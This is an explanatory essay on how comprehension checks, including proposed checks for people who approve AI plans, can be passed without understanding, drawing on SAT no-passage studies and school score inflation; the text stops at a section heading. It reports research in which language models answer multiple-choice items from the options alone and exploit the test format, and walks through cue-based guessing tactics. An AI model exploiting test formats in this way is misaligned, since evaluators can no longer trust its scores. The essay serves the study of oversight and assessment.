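# Passing comprehension checks without understanding, and what it means for people who review AI plans

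## What comprehension checks are for and how they can be passed without understanding

A comprehension check is a test in which a pass is treated as evidence that a person understands a particular text, plan, system or piece of work. Schoolchildren take short ones after reading a passage. Pilots and nuclear reactor operators take much longer ones before a regulator licenses them, and accountants take them at the end of in-house training courses. In 2026, several groups of researchers proposed similar checks for people who approve the work of AI systems.

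Suppose an AI system has drawn up a forty-step plan to move a hospital's appointment records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. Before the system may start, a reviewer must read the plan, answer five questions about it and approve it. She answers all five correctly and approves the plan. She may understand it, but she could also have passed because the wrong options were silly, she had stock answers ready, her manager had drilled her on the likely questions, or a colleague who took the same check on Friday had told her what was on it. In any of those cases, the hospital knows very little about whether she would notice that step 31 deletes the old records before anyone has tested the new ones.

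### Why test the reviewer at all

Companies and lawmakers rely heavily on human approval to guard against AI mistakes, but there is growing evidence that approval alone offers little protection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one AI action after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper also reports that even experienced software developers take an AI system's plan as a faithful guide to what the system will do, and assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

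The volume of work makes this worse. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. The paper treats approval without comprehension as meaningless and proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for AI-written research. Such a check is meant to provide better evidence of understanding than a click on an "approve" button. Whether it does depends on how well it distinguishes people who understand the work from people who don't.

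### What "understanding" means here

For this purpose, a reviewer understands a plan if she can explain it, predict what would happen in situations it does not describe, and notice when it is wrong. In the hospital case, she can explain why the old database stays readable until Sunday. She can work out what happens to an appointment that a clinic books during the copying, which the plan does not cover. She also notices that step 31 is wrong.

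Explaining a plan is easier to fake than making predictions about it or noticing errors in it, because the plan supplies most of the words and a fair paraphrase sounds much like an explanation. The other two require something that is not in the plan.

The definition is close to one in *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which argues for a minimum level of human understanding wherever people are responsible for the work of AI. In its account, an overseer must be able to test an output rather than accept it because it looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a task should stop. *Position* argues that strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for failure in another, and that people should demonstrate all three without AI help because the overseer matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

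*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides noticing an error into having the right information, detecting the relevant cue in it, and interpreting that cue correctly. A reviewer can read step 31 and see that it deletes something, but still mistake the deletion for routine cleanup.

None of this requires her to be able to write the plan herself. Lin and colleagues similarly hold that software developers need not memorise a programming language's syntax but do need to reason about how the software can fail and what must stay true while it runs. But understanding, as defined here, takes more than memory. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, measured understanding as short-term recall, but a reviewer could recall all forty steps of the plan without being able to say what a missing one would do.

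That study still offers some evidence that understanding takes time. Seven of its sessions ended with the person understanding the work, and in all seven the person had questioned the AI or guided it critically. Five of the seven people were experts. On average, the seven completed only 23 percent of the task. Seven sessions are too few to settle anything, but the result fits common experience, and a reviewer with a queue of plans has a constant reason to want to pass the check without understanding the plan.

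### When a pass is evidence

Passing a comprehension check is evidence of understanding only to the extent that people who don't understand would fail it. If everyone who opens the hospital's plan gets five out of five, including people who skipped to the last page, then a reviewer's five out of five is no evidence that she understands the plan. The strength of the evidence depends on the false-pass rate, which is the share of people without the required understanding who pass the check. (Testing specialists call each such case a false positive.) It also depends on how common understanding is among the people who take the check.

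*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why short tests can work even though there are endless ways to get a plan wrong. It treats a person's grasp of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example valid or invalid, and calls the correct function *f\**. The set of ways people actually interpret the concept, *F*ₕ, is small because human misunderstandings follow patterns. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get haiku after haiku wrong in the same way. A tester can therefore look for what the paper calls a keystone, a minimal set of questions such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it everywhere.

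Mancoridis and colleagues built the framework to show that exams designed for people may be poor tests of language models, which might misunderstand things in ways no person would. But the framework also assumes that people answer from their own interpretation of the subject. A reviewer who repeats what a colleague told her isn't applying any interpretation of the plan, so the limits on how people misunderstand things no longer restrict which questions she can answer correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues say that nobody can pass a well-designed game theory exam without understanding the field's central ideas. That is plausible for a candidate who hasn't seen the questions before and can rely only on their own understanding of the subject.

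Comprehension checks are also harder to write for new plans. Teachers have seen generations of people misunderstand haiku, so they know which questions reveal a misunderstanding. Nobody has yet seen how people misread a plan that an AI system has just written, so whoever writes the five questions has to guess which ones will work.

### Four routes to an empty pass

Test-wiseness is usually defined as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. The definition comes from a 1965 paper by Millman, Bishop and Ebel, quoted in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores* (Tsuchihira, 2008). They add that test-wiseness is logically independent of knowledge of the subject. A person can have either one without the other, so one cannot tell from a high score which of them produced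 it.

Tsuchihira reprints some questions that can be answered without understanding. One is about why the Karamajong tribesmen were easily frightened by soldiers, and the options are that they were (a) not warlike, (b) non-aggressive, (c) peace-loving or (d) unarmed. The first three mean the same thing and only one answer can be right, so a reader who has never heard of the Karamajong can pick (d) and get the mark. In another question, only one of the four options fits the grammar of the sentence. The hospital's check would have the same weakness if the right answer were always the longest and most carefully worded of the four.

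Cues like these make a short test much easier to pass by guessing. On a five-question test with four options per question, someone guessing at random gets every question right about once in a thousand attempts. If cues rule out two options per question, the chance rises to one in 32. With the same cues and a pass mark of four out of five, nearly one guesser in five passes.

Test-wiseness seems to have a modest effect on real exam scores. In *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985), 39 new medical students averaged about 65 percent on questions written to measure test-wiseness, so the skill is fairly common. Tsuchihira found a correlation of 0.38 between test-wiseness and English listening scores among 67 Japanese students, though her measure of test-wiseness was unreliable and better readers may have done better on both tests. In *Test-wiseness* (1990), Vanchu studied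 735 school-leavers in British Columbia and found that test-wiseness accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in their English exam scores. Test-wise students differed from the others on multiple-choice and short-answer questions, but not significantly on the essay. Professional testers wrote these exams, however, and a quiz that someone writes in ten minutes about one plan will probably contain more clues to its answers.

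Open questions remove most of those cues, but a person can still prepare an answer to an expected question and give it without the understanding it is meant to show. Mitchell and colleagues suggest interrupting reviewers at important moments to ask, for example, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Answering takes some thought the first time, but by the twentieth a reviewer may have found that "the test data resemble the real data" will do for almost any plan. Lin and colleagues call this decay ritualisation and count it among the ways well-meant prompts turn into box-checking. Rehearsal is harmless in itself, since someone who understands a plan may also have practised explaining it, but that person can sound the same as someone who has only rehearsed the answer.

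Coaching is help from others in preparing for a particular test. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a US association of testing specialists, defines it as planned, short-term instruction given before a test mainly to raise scores. It may or may not teach the subject. *Teaching to the Test*, from the US educators' association ASCD, describes teachers who drill pupils on "clone items", practice questions that are hard to tell apart from the real ones. A hospital manager who needs plans approved by Friday could do much the same by giving the reviewer a half-hour briefing on what the check usually covers. The reviewer might then honestly believe that she had prepared.

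Preknowledge means having seen the actual questions or answers before the test. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* points out that when people take the same test on different days, those who go first can pass the questions on by word of mouth or online. Preknowledge also combines easily with coaching. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* simulated what would happen if a stolen copy of a German medical-school admission test reached preparation courses. The simulation assumed that 92 of the next year's 920 applicants had attended these courses and that they answered 90 percent of the eleven repeated questions correctly. In such a case, some applicants might well take the questions for ordinary practice material.

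### Gaming, cheating and honest study

Some people who pass a check without understanding have done nothing wrong, and some kinds of preparation don't lead to such a pass. In *Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices*, Popham (1991) proposes that preparation should not violate professional ethics and should not raise scores without also raising mastery of what the test covers. Applied to people taking a comprehension check, these standards suggest a rough distinction between cheating, which breaks a rule or a duty of honesty, gaming, which breaks no rule but raises the score without improving understanding, and honest study, which raises both.

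Popham applied his two standards to five common classroom practices. Drilling pupils on the current test fails both standards. Drilling them on an earlier version fails the second, because scores are likely to rise faster than knowledge. Practising only in the test's own format also fails the second. He approves of practice in varied formats. He also approves of a short general lesson in how to take tests, because pupils who are thrown off by an unfamiliar format will score below what they know. Scores can be more accurate if all pupils have a little test-taking skill.

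Popham asked 172 teachers, administrators and school board members about the five practices, and they disagreed about which were acceptable. Depending on the group, between 6 and 36 percent accepted practice with questions copied from the current test, and between 25 and 68 percent accepted practice with an old version. Medical educators face similar grey areas. *Exploring sensitive topics in assessment research through vignette-based interviewing* (Western, Hislop and Hope, 2026) presents short fictional cases about practical exams with simulated patients. In one, a student learns exam details by accident and uses them. In another, a student recites a treatment that the examiner once taught, knows it is out of date, and earns an "excellent".

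Learning past questions that the examining body has published cannot be cheating, because anyone can read them. A candidate who works through them to find out why each answer is right is studying. If she memorises the answers and the next test draws on the same questions, she has preknowledge without having been dishonest. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* makes a similar distinction between questions that have become familiar through overuse and questions that students obtain illicitly, and counts only the second as cheating. An organisation needs that distinction to decide whom to discipline, but it makes almost no difference to the value of the pass, because a memorised answer doesn't show understanding, however the candidate got it.

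Suppose the reviewer approved the hospital's plan on Monday without reading it, learned on Tuesday that someone would question her about it on Thursday, and spent Wednesday studying it properly. By Popham's standards she has done nothing wrong, and by Thursday she does understand the plan. Yet Bodkin and colleagues would count this as "cramming", because they want to know what she understood when she approved it. If the check had come before the approval, the hospital would have wanted her to spend that day studying. Because she studied afterwards, her correct answers don't show whether she understood the plan when she approved it, and the hospital learns nothing from them about the other plans she approved that week.

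## Reading tests answered without the reading passage

School reading tests are the most familiar comprehension checks, and a simple way to find out whether they work is to give people the questions without the passage. If they still score well, a high score isn't good evidence that someone understood the passage, or even read it. Psychologists have run this experiment several times on the SAT, a US college entrance exam. In the dispute that followed, both sides accepted that students can answer many of the questions without the passages, but they disagreed for years about whether this matters.

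### The SAT experiments

Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, ran two experiments with 197 college students. Students who never saw the passages scored well above the roughly 20 percent expected from blind guessing, since SAT questions had five options at the time. Those who did best without the passages also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard for ordinary SAT candidates who had them. Katz and colleagues concluded that the scores depended substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

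Before the SAT changed, researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which wrote the test, also tried removing the passages from questions like those planned for the new version. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave these questions to verbally able students in eight secondary schools. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, a short report in the newspaper Education Week, writes that the researchers compared 350 students who worked without the passages with 10,000 who had taken the new test with passages in trials. The 350 did better than chance but worse than the 10,000, with gaps of up to 21 percentage points on individual questions.

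If 21 points was the largest gap on any question, the passage made the difference for at most about one student in five, which is surprisingly few. But the students without passages were unusually good with words, and the 10,000 were probably a more ordinary group, so the comparison understates how much the passage helped.

Powers and Wilson also asked the students how they had chosen their answers. Most often, the students had looked for answers consistent with the other questions, or had reconstructed the missing passage's main theme from the whole set of questions and options. These two strategies also led to correct answers more often than the others did, according to both the 1993 report and the later journal article, Powers and Wilson-Leung (1995), *Answering the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions without the Passages*. Suppose one question asks why critics "at first" ignored a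 painter, another asks what her later admirers valued, and a third asks about the author's attitude to her. A student can guess that the author admires the painter and rule out any option that calls her work ordinary.

The new exam, the SAT-I, did not solve the problem. In 1999, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reported results from two parallel forms of the test, which students took with and without the passages. Students without the passages again did much better than chance, and their scores correlated strongly with their verbal SAT scores. The study classed more than 60 percent of the questions as flawed.

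That figure may be less serious than it sounds. *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (Sorrells and Britton, 1997) describes the standard that Katz and a colleague had applied in earlier work, which was that without the passage, the wrong options should attract people at least as often as the right one does. On more than 60 percent of the questions in that work, the right option was more popular. If the 1999 study used the same standard, a question could count as flawed because 30 percent of students picked the right answer and no wrong answer attracted more than 25 percent. Most people would still get such a question wrong without the passage.

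### Does it matter that students can do without the passage?

Freedle and Kostin, two ETS researchers, thought that Katz's group had drawn the wrong conclusion. In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994), they looked instead at what makes a reading question hard. They described questions from the SAT and other entrance exams using 65 variables, 46 about the passage and 19 about the question, and used regression to find out which ones predicted difficulty. The passage variables sometimes accounted for more than half of the variation in difficulty, while the question variables accounted for little. The passage variables shouldn't matter much if students were mostly answering from the questions and options alone.

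Sorrells and Britton note that some of the variables measured overlap between the passage and the question, such as shared words. Of the eight significant predictors, seven concerned the passage or this overlap, and only one concerned the question alone. Freedle and Kostin concluded that students must be using the passages. They accepted that students could answer many questions without them, but thought students were unlikely to do so in a real exam.

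Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), giving less weight to the high scores without passages than to the correlation between scores with and without them. They argued that if the same people do well with or without the passage, understanding it can't be contributing much.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Good readers usually have large vocabularies, know a lot and notice when two statements don't fit together. They would therefore do better than poor readers both without the passages and with them, even if every student in the second group read every passage carefully. The high scores aren't conclusive either, because they show what students can do without a passage, and students may not do the same when they have one.

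Freedle and Kostin's regression has a similar weakness, though. A passage full of abstract words tends to come with questions full of abstract words, so a feature of the passage can predict which questions will be hard even for people who never see the passage. A regression across questions also measures averages, so it can show that passages matter to students in general without showing whether a particular student who got seven out of eight had read anything.

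In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, Freedle and Kostin (1996) explained the correlation differently. They found that people guess better when there are more questions about the same missing passage, because each question adds information about it. A question's difficulty without the passage also matches its difficulty with the passage more closely. Their explanation is that people look for a unifying theme both when they read a passage and when they try to work out what a missing one was about. Since this is part of what good readers do, they argued, the SAT reading test is probably valid after all.

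This is a reasonable defence of the SAT as a college entrance exam. A college wants to know who reads well in general, and a student who can reconstruct a missing passage from eight questions probably does. But the defence doesn't work for a test meant to show whether someone has understood a particular text, because that student can answer the questions without having read it.

Freedle and Kostin had said that better evidence would be whether people who score well end up with a coherent picture of the text. Sorrells and Britton ran a study that bears on this. They had 347 US Air Force recruits read 16 passages, half from the SAT and half from a military entrance test. The recruits answered the usual multiple-choice questions and also took a test of how they related the main concepts in each passage to one another. The researchers scored this second test against the answers of experts who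 had read the same passage. The two tests measured very similar things. This gives some support to Freedle and Kostin, although recruits who already knew the subject would have had an advantage on both tests.

Time pressure may matter more than either side's statistics. Viadero reports that most students in Powers and Wilson's study recommended reading the passages, but half said answering without them might help if time was short. People who have to pass a check before they can get on with their work are more likely to be short of time than exam candidates, who have set aside a morning for the test.

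### Six cues and how to use them

Reconstructing a passage takes a set of related questions, but a test-wise person can often do well on a single question too. The 1985 instrument *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* covers six cues, most of which come from question writers' habits.

| Cue | Why it works | What a test-wise person does |
|---|---|---|
| Similar options | Two options mean the same thing, but only one answer can be right | Rules out both |
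| Umbrella term | One option includes the others, as "symptoms of infection" includes "fever" and "cough" | Picks the broad option |
| Give-away in another item | A different question on the test contains the answer | Looks through the rest of the test |
| Convergence | Writers often make wrong options by changing part of the right one | Picks the option that shares most with the others |
| Length | Writers add detail to the right option so that nobody can dispute it | Picks the longest option |
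| Overlap of stem and option | A word from the question (the "stem") appears again in the right option | Picks the option with the matching word |

Here is an invented question about a missing passage on an invented lighthouse:

Why did the keepers at Port Hallam replace the oil lamp in their lighthouse?

- (a) It was expensive to run.
- (b) It cost a lot to run.
- (c) It gave off smoke, which blackened the glass and hid the lighthouse from ships in bad weather.
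- (d) It gave off smoke, which annoyed the keepers.
- (e) It was French.

Options (a) and (b) mean the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer. That leaves three. Options (c) and (d) both begin with smoke, which suggests the writer made one by altering the other, so (e) is probably filler. Of the remaining two, (c) is much longer and more specific. Both repeat a word from the question ("lighthouse" in one, "keepers" in the other), so overlap doesn't help. But if a later question begins "Once the glass stayed clean...", (c) is almost certainly right.

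Someone who knows nothing about Port Hallam has gone from a one in five chance of answering correctly to near certainty. But the cues depend on the writer's habits. A writer who knows about the cues could make (c) the wrong answer, and a test-wise person would then do worse than someone guessing at random.

The 1985 test had two forms, each with 24 questions with medical content, four for every cue. Each form was only moderately reliable, with a coefficient of 0.65, and scores on the two forms correlated at 0.68, so the test was a rough measure of any one student's skill. The study also raised doubts about whether the convergence questions were worth keeping. Nursing and medical students improved significantly on the test after instruction in test-taking. People can therefore learn test-wiseness, and a coach can teach it to a reviewer without mentioning the plan.

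### Measuring the no-text baseline

The SAT experiments suggest measuring a comprehension check's no-text baseline, which is the average score people get on the questions without seeing the text. Anyone can do this by giving only the questions to people like those who will take the real check and asking them to try their best. The tester then compares their average score with chance, which is one divided by the number of options.

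A simple model gives some sense of what the gap means. Suppose people can answer a share *k* of the questions without the text and guess blindly on the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing right. Their average score *b* will be

*b* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

With five options and a baseline of 45 percent, *k* is 0.25 / 0.8, or about 31 percent, as if nearly a third of the questions didn't need the text. This is only a rough summary, because people are more likely to rule out an option or two on many questions than to be sure of a few answers and have no idea about the rest.

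People who haven't read the passage don't always score well above chance. *PoTeC*, a collection of eye-movement recordings from people reading German texts, includes four-option questions about each text. When its researchers gave the questions to people online who hadn't read the texts, scores were close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and graduates did about as well as people with other backgrounds. People who had read the texts did significantly better. Perhaps some of the online participants didn't try hard, but the result suggests that careful writers can produce multiple-choice questions that require the text.

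The no-text baseline is an average score, which is different from the false-pass rate. If everyone has a 45 percent chance of answering each question correctly without the text, about one person in 54 will get all five questions right on a five-question check. If instead half of them have a 20 percent chance on each question and the other half have a 70 percent chance, the average is still 45 percent, but about one in 12 will get all five right, nearly all of them from the stronger half. Katz and colleagues' results suggest that real groups are uneven in this way, since students with better verbal scores did better without the passages. The people an organisation picks to review complicated plans are likely to be in the stronger half.

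A high baseline shows that the check can't reliably distinguish people who have the text from people who never opened it. It doesn't show that people who have the text are ignoring it, or where the correct answers come from. People may already know the subject, use cues in the options or piece answers together from other questions.

A low baseline is only limited evidence that a question tests understanding. If a question asks for the date in the third paragraph, people without the passage will score close to chance, but anyone who has the passage can find the date without understanding the text. A baseline measured before the check goes into use also leaves out people who later hear the answers from a colleague.

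### Language models shown only the options

Researchers have also tested language models on the answer options alone, without the question. The results show how much information a set of options can contain. Most of these tests have no passage, though, so the results don't show how well a model can answer reading questions without the text.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, but showed them only the answer options and not the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter, in one case by 33 percentage points. This was still a surprising result in 2024. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the answers. When all four options were copies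 of the right answer, so that only a memory of the correct letter could help, the models hardly ever beat the same baseline. In some cases a model could work out the missing question.

A year later, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone. The table shows its scores and the value of *k* that the formula above gives for each.

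| Benchmark | Options per question | Chance | Score from options alone | Estimated *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (everyday common sense) | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Three of these benchmarks were attempts to improve on older ones. TruthfulQA v2 came out after two other researchers had shown that picking the odd one out worked well on the original. It has two options per question instead of four, but the trained model could still usually tell which was right. MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of four, which makes blind guessing much less likely to succeed, but a language model wrote the extra wrong answers, and they seem to have had something in common that the trained model could detect. GoldenSwag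 is a cleaned-up selection from HellaSwag. It looks better than HellaSwag when researchers simply ask a model to guess from the options, but the trained model scored 93 percent on GoldenSwag and 87 percent on HellaSwag.

As with the SAT, models that can answer from the options alone don't necessarily rely on them when they can also see the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, made a more direct comparison than the SAT dispute ever had, by varying when a model saw the options. If a model could reason only before seeing them, its multiple-choice score was a good guide to how well it would do without options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than they did without options, because they used information in the options. This result is about models rather than students, but it shows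 that a test-taker with the full question can still take advantage of the format.

Chandak and colleagues found many such false passes in mathematics. They compared a model's multiple-choice results on hard problems with a rule-based check of the answers it wrote without seeing any options. The two agreed poorly, and in 85 percent of the errors the model got multiple-choice credit it hadn't earned.

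*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines how models choose answers without seeing the question. All 12 models tested scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on a set of school science questions where chance was about 25 percent. The researchers then read 180 samples of the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question, much as Powers and Wilson's students had tried to reconstruct the passage. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one 83 percent of the time if its answer was right and 9 percent of the time if its answer was wrong.

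This led the same research group to argue that options-only scores exaggerate the problem. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) checked 12 benchmarks and set aside every item where the models had inferred the question from the options. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of questions with a suspected shortcut from 83 percent to 6 percent. Removing the questions that still had shortcuts didn't change the ranking of ten models.

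That correction makes sense for a test of general knowledge, since a model that can infer a science question and answer it does know some science. Applying it to a comprehension check would be a mistake, because someone who infers the point of a question and answers from general knowledge hasn't shown any understanding of the text. That should count as a failure of the question.

Bad questions can sometimes be fixed easily. In one example from Balepur, Desai and Rudinger's paper, the question was which object demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model given only the options correctly chose the engine, because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got it wrong.

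But repairs can introduce new problems. *BenchMarker* estimates that the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7 percent in MMLU to 17 percent in MMLU-Pro, and that the share with more than one correct option rose from 10 to 22 percent. Anyone who rewrites a check therefore needs to measure its baseline again. A language model can do a first round of this cheaply, including for questions about an AI system's plan.

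## Score inflation in school accountability tests

A no-text baseline measured before a test goes into use can't show what happens once people have seen the test many times and their jobs depend on the results. School accountability tests offer evidence on this. US states and school districts have used test scores to hold schools to account since the 1980s, so teachers have had years to learn what is on the tests and good reason to do so. Researchers who compared these scores with results on other tests of the same subjects often found score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the knowledge the scores are meant to measure.

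The general pattern is called Campbell's law, after the US social scientist Donald Campbell. He wrote in 1979 that the more people use a number to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Koretz and Béguin (2010) quote the law in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* but don't think it is a reason to give up on such numbers, since schools may improve overall despite the distortion. Campbell's law doesn't predict how large the distortion will be, so someone has to find out by measuring the same knowledge in another way.

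### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, did this in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district published its schools' results, and people there saw the test as high-stakes. Its third-graders, aged eight or nine, took one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a different but fairly similar one from 1987.

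In 1990, the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Nobody had prepared these children for it. If the 1986 scores had reflected a general grasp of mathematics, and teaching had not got worse, these children should have done about as well.

The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents. In this unit, 0.1 is one month of the school year, and 3.7 is the national median for third-graders in spring.

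| Test | Year | Median school's score |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, in its last year of use | 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, in its first year of use | 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, given by the researchers | 1990 | 3.83 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched tests, partly because the new test compared children with a more recent and stronger national sample. The recovery that followed must have looked like progress, even though children in 1990 were about four months behind those in 1986 on the old test. When the researchers rescored the old test against a similarly recent national sample, the median dropped to 3.7, six months below the district's result for that year. In five of the 36 schools, the gap was a year or more.

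About 750 of the children took both tests in 1990, which allows a more direct comparison. In mathematics, the median child was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and at the 51st on the old one.

The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as the district's new one but used different kinds of questions, some open-ended. Such questions are harder for everyone, so the researchers used two other districts to adjust for the difference. After this adjustment, the children still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the district's test.

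To check whether children tried less on tests that didn't count, the researchers gave some classes a second version of the district's new test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the real one. Scores were within one month of the originals in every subject, so lack of effort probably wasn't the main problem. But only about 135 children took this version, and they were stronger than the rest of the sample.

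The reading results are less clear. On the old test, the median school fell from 3.8 to about 3.4, much as in mathematics. But scores on the new test had dropped to 3.0 in 1987 and never really recovered, so in 1990 the children did about equally badly on both tests. They might have lost their familiarity with the old test or become worse readers. A general decline can't fully explain the mathematics results, because scores on the new mathematics test were rising.

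### Kentucky's test and the national test

Kentucky introduced a statewide test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), in 1992 and used it to reward and penalise schools. Scores rose quickly. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined whether pupils had learned that much more.

They compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. NAEP has no consequences for schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. The comparison was fairer than most because Kentucky had designed KIRIS partly to reflect what NAEP covers.

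Fourth-graders made large gains in reading on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but none on NAEP. In mathematics, fourth- and eighth-graders improved on NAEP, but only about a quarter as much as on KIRIS, and no more than was typical of other states.

Many Kentucky teachers seem to have known that their schools' early gains were inflated. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers attributed those gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. They also reported broad changes in how they taught, which may have taken longer to help. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that Kentucky's fourth-graders improved at reading on NAEP between 1994 and 1998. Some people had doubted this because the 1998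 test left out some pupils with disabilities, but a researcher who adjusted for that found the gains were as large as first reported. Early scores can therefore be inflated even where pupils later make real progress.

Kentucky was an extreme case, but not the only one. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites several studies in which gains on state tests were two to six times as large as gains on NAEP. One of them, RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, raised doubts about Texas's apparent success. The 2016 paper also cites a gain in fourth-grade reading, estimated at about three quarters of a standard deviation, that had no counterpart on NAEP. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 77th.

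Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) report earlier research on 26 states, where scores on state tests rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores between 2003 and 2005. The gap in Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores was about nine times as large, also over two years. Reardon, Ho and Min compare having both tests to having two watches that show different times, and they combine the results instead of assuming that NAEP is always right. The two tests never cover exactly the same material, so some difference between their results would be normal even without inflation.

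### Teaching, reallocation and coaching

No test can cover a whole subject, so a test score is useful only if the questions represent the rest of what pupils should know. Koretz, writing in Education Week (2008), compares this to a political poll, which can represent a country with a small sample of its people. The poll would be useless if a candidate knew who was in the sample and campaigned only to them.

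Koretz and Béguin describe a test as a function of many separate elements of performance. If a pupil's performance on element *i* is *π*ᵢ and the test score is *ζ* = *f*(*π*), the element's test weight is

*λ*ᵢ = ∂*ζ* / ∂*π*ᵢ,

or how much the score changes when performance on that element changes a little. Each element also has an inference weight, which is how much it matters for the conclusion that people want to draw from the score. Scores can become inflated where the two kinds of weight differ. An important topic that never appears on the test has a large inference weight but a test weight of zero. Being good at eliminating wrong options has some test weight but no inference weight.

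Koretz distinguishes three kinds of test preparation, leaving aside cheating. The first is teaching the subject better or for longer, which raises scores because pupils know more. The second is reallocation, moving lesson time and other resources towards what the test covers. The third is coaching, which Koretz defines more narrowly than the NCME glossary does, as drilling pupils on details of the test that don't matter for the conclusion drawn from their scores.

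#### Why reallocation inflates scores

Suppose a mathematics course has ten equally important topics but the test covers only five of them. Pupils start out knowing 60 percent of each topic. Their teacher then moves time from the untested topics to the tested ones, and a year later pupils know 80 percent of the tested topics and 50 percent of the others. The test score rises by 20 points, from 60 to 80. Average knowledge of the whole course rises by only 5 points, from 60 to 65, so 15 of the 20 points are inflation.

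The pupils have learned the five tested topics, and the test measures their knowledge of those topics correctly. The error is treating the average of those five topics as a measure of all ten. Even if pupils' knowledge of the other five had stayed the same, their knowledge of the whole course would have risen by 10 points and the score by 20.

Reallocation doesn't inflate scores if teachers take the time from material that pupils don't need to know, or if the test covers everything that matters. Koretz (2005) explains in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching the test to the official curriculum isn't enough to prevent inflation, because even if every question is about something important, the test will still leave out other important things.

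#### Why coaching inflates scores

Coaching can make even the score for a single topic misleading. Koretz and Béguin give an example from a preparation book for a Massachusetts test. In a right-angled triangle, the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest, which is Pythagoras's theorem. Pupils can't easily calculate square roots by hand, so question writers usually choose triangles whose sides are whole numbers. The book therefore advises pupils to learn the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who sees a right-angled triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 can double 3:4:5 and answer 10 without knowing the theorem.

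Some coaching teaches real subject matter. The same book teaches the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, because it often comes up on the test. The rule is true, and pupils may as well know it. But if the test uses it to represent all of plane geometry, pupils who have learned only this rule will seem to know much more geometry than they do.

Teachers can coach pupils even for open questions by studying how examiners award marks. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on marking guides: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." A pupil can learn to put whatever earns marks into an explanation without getting better at explaining.

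#### Preparing for a test also teaches

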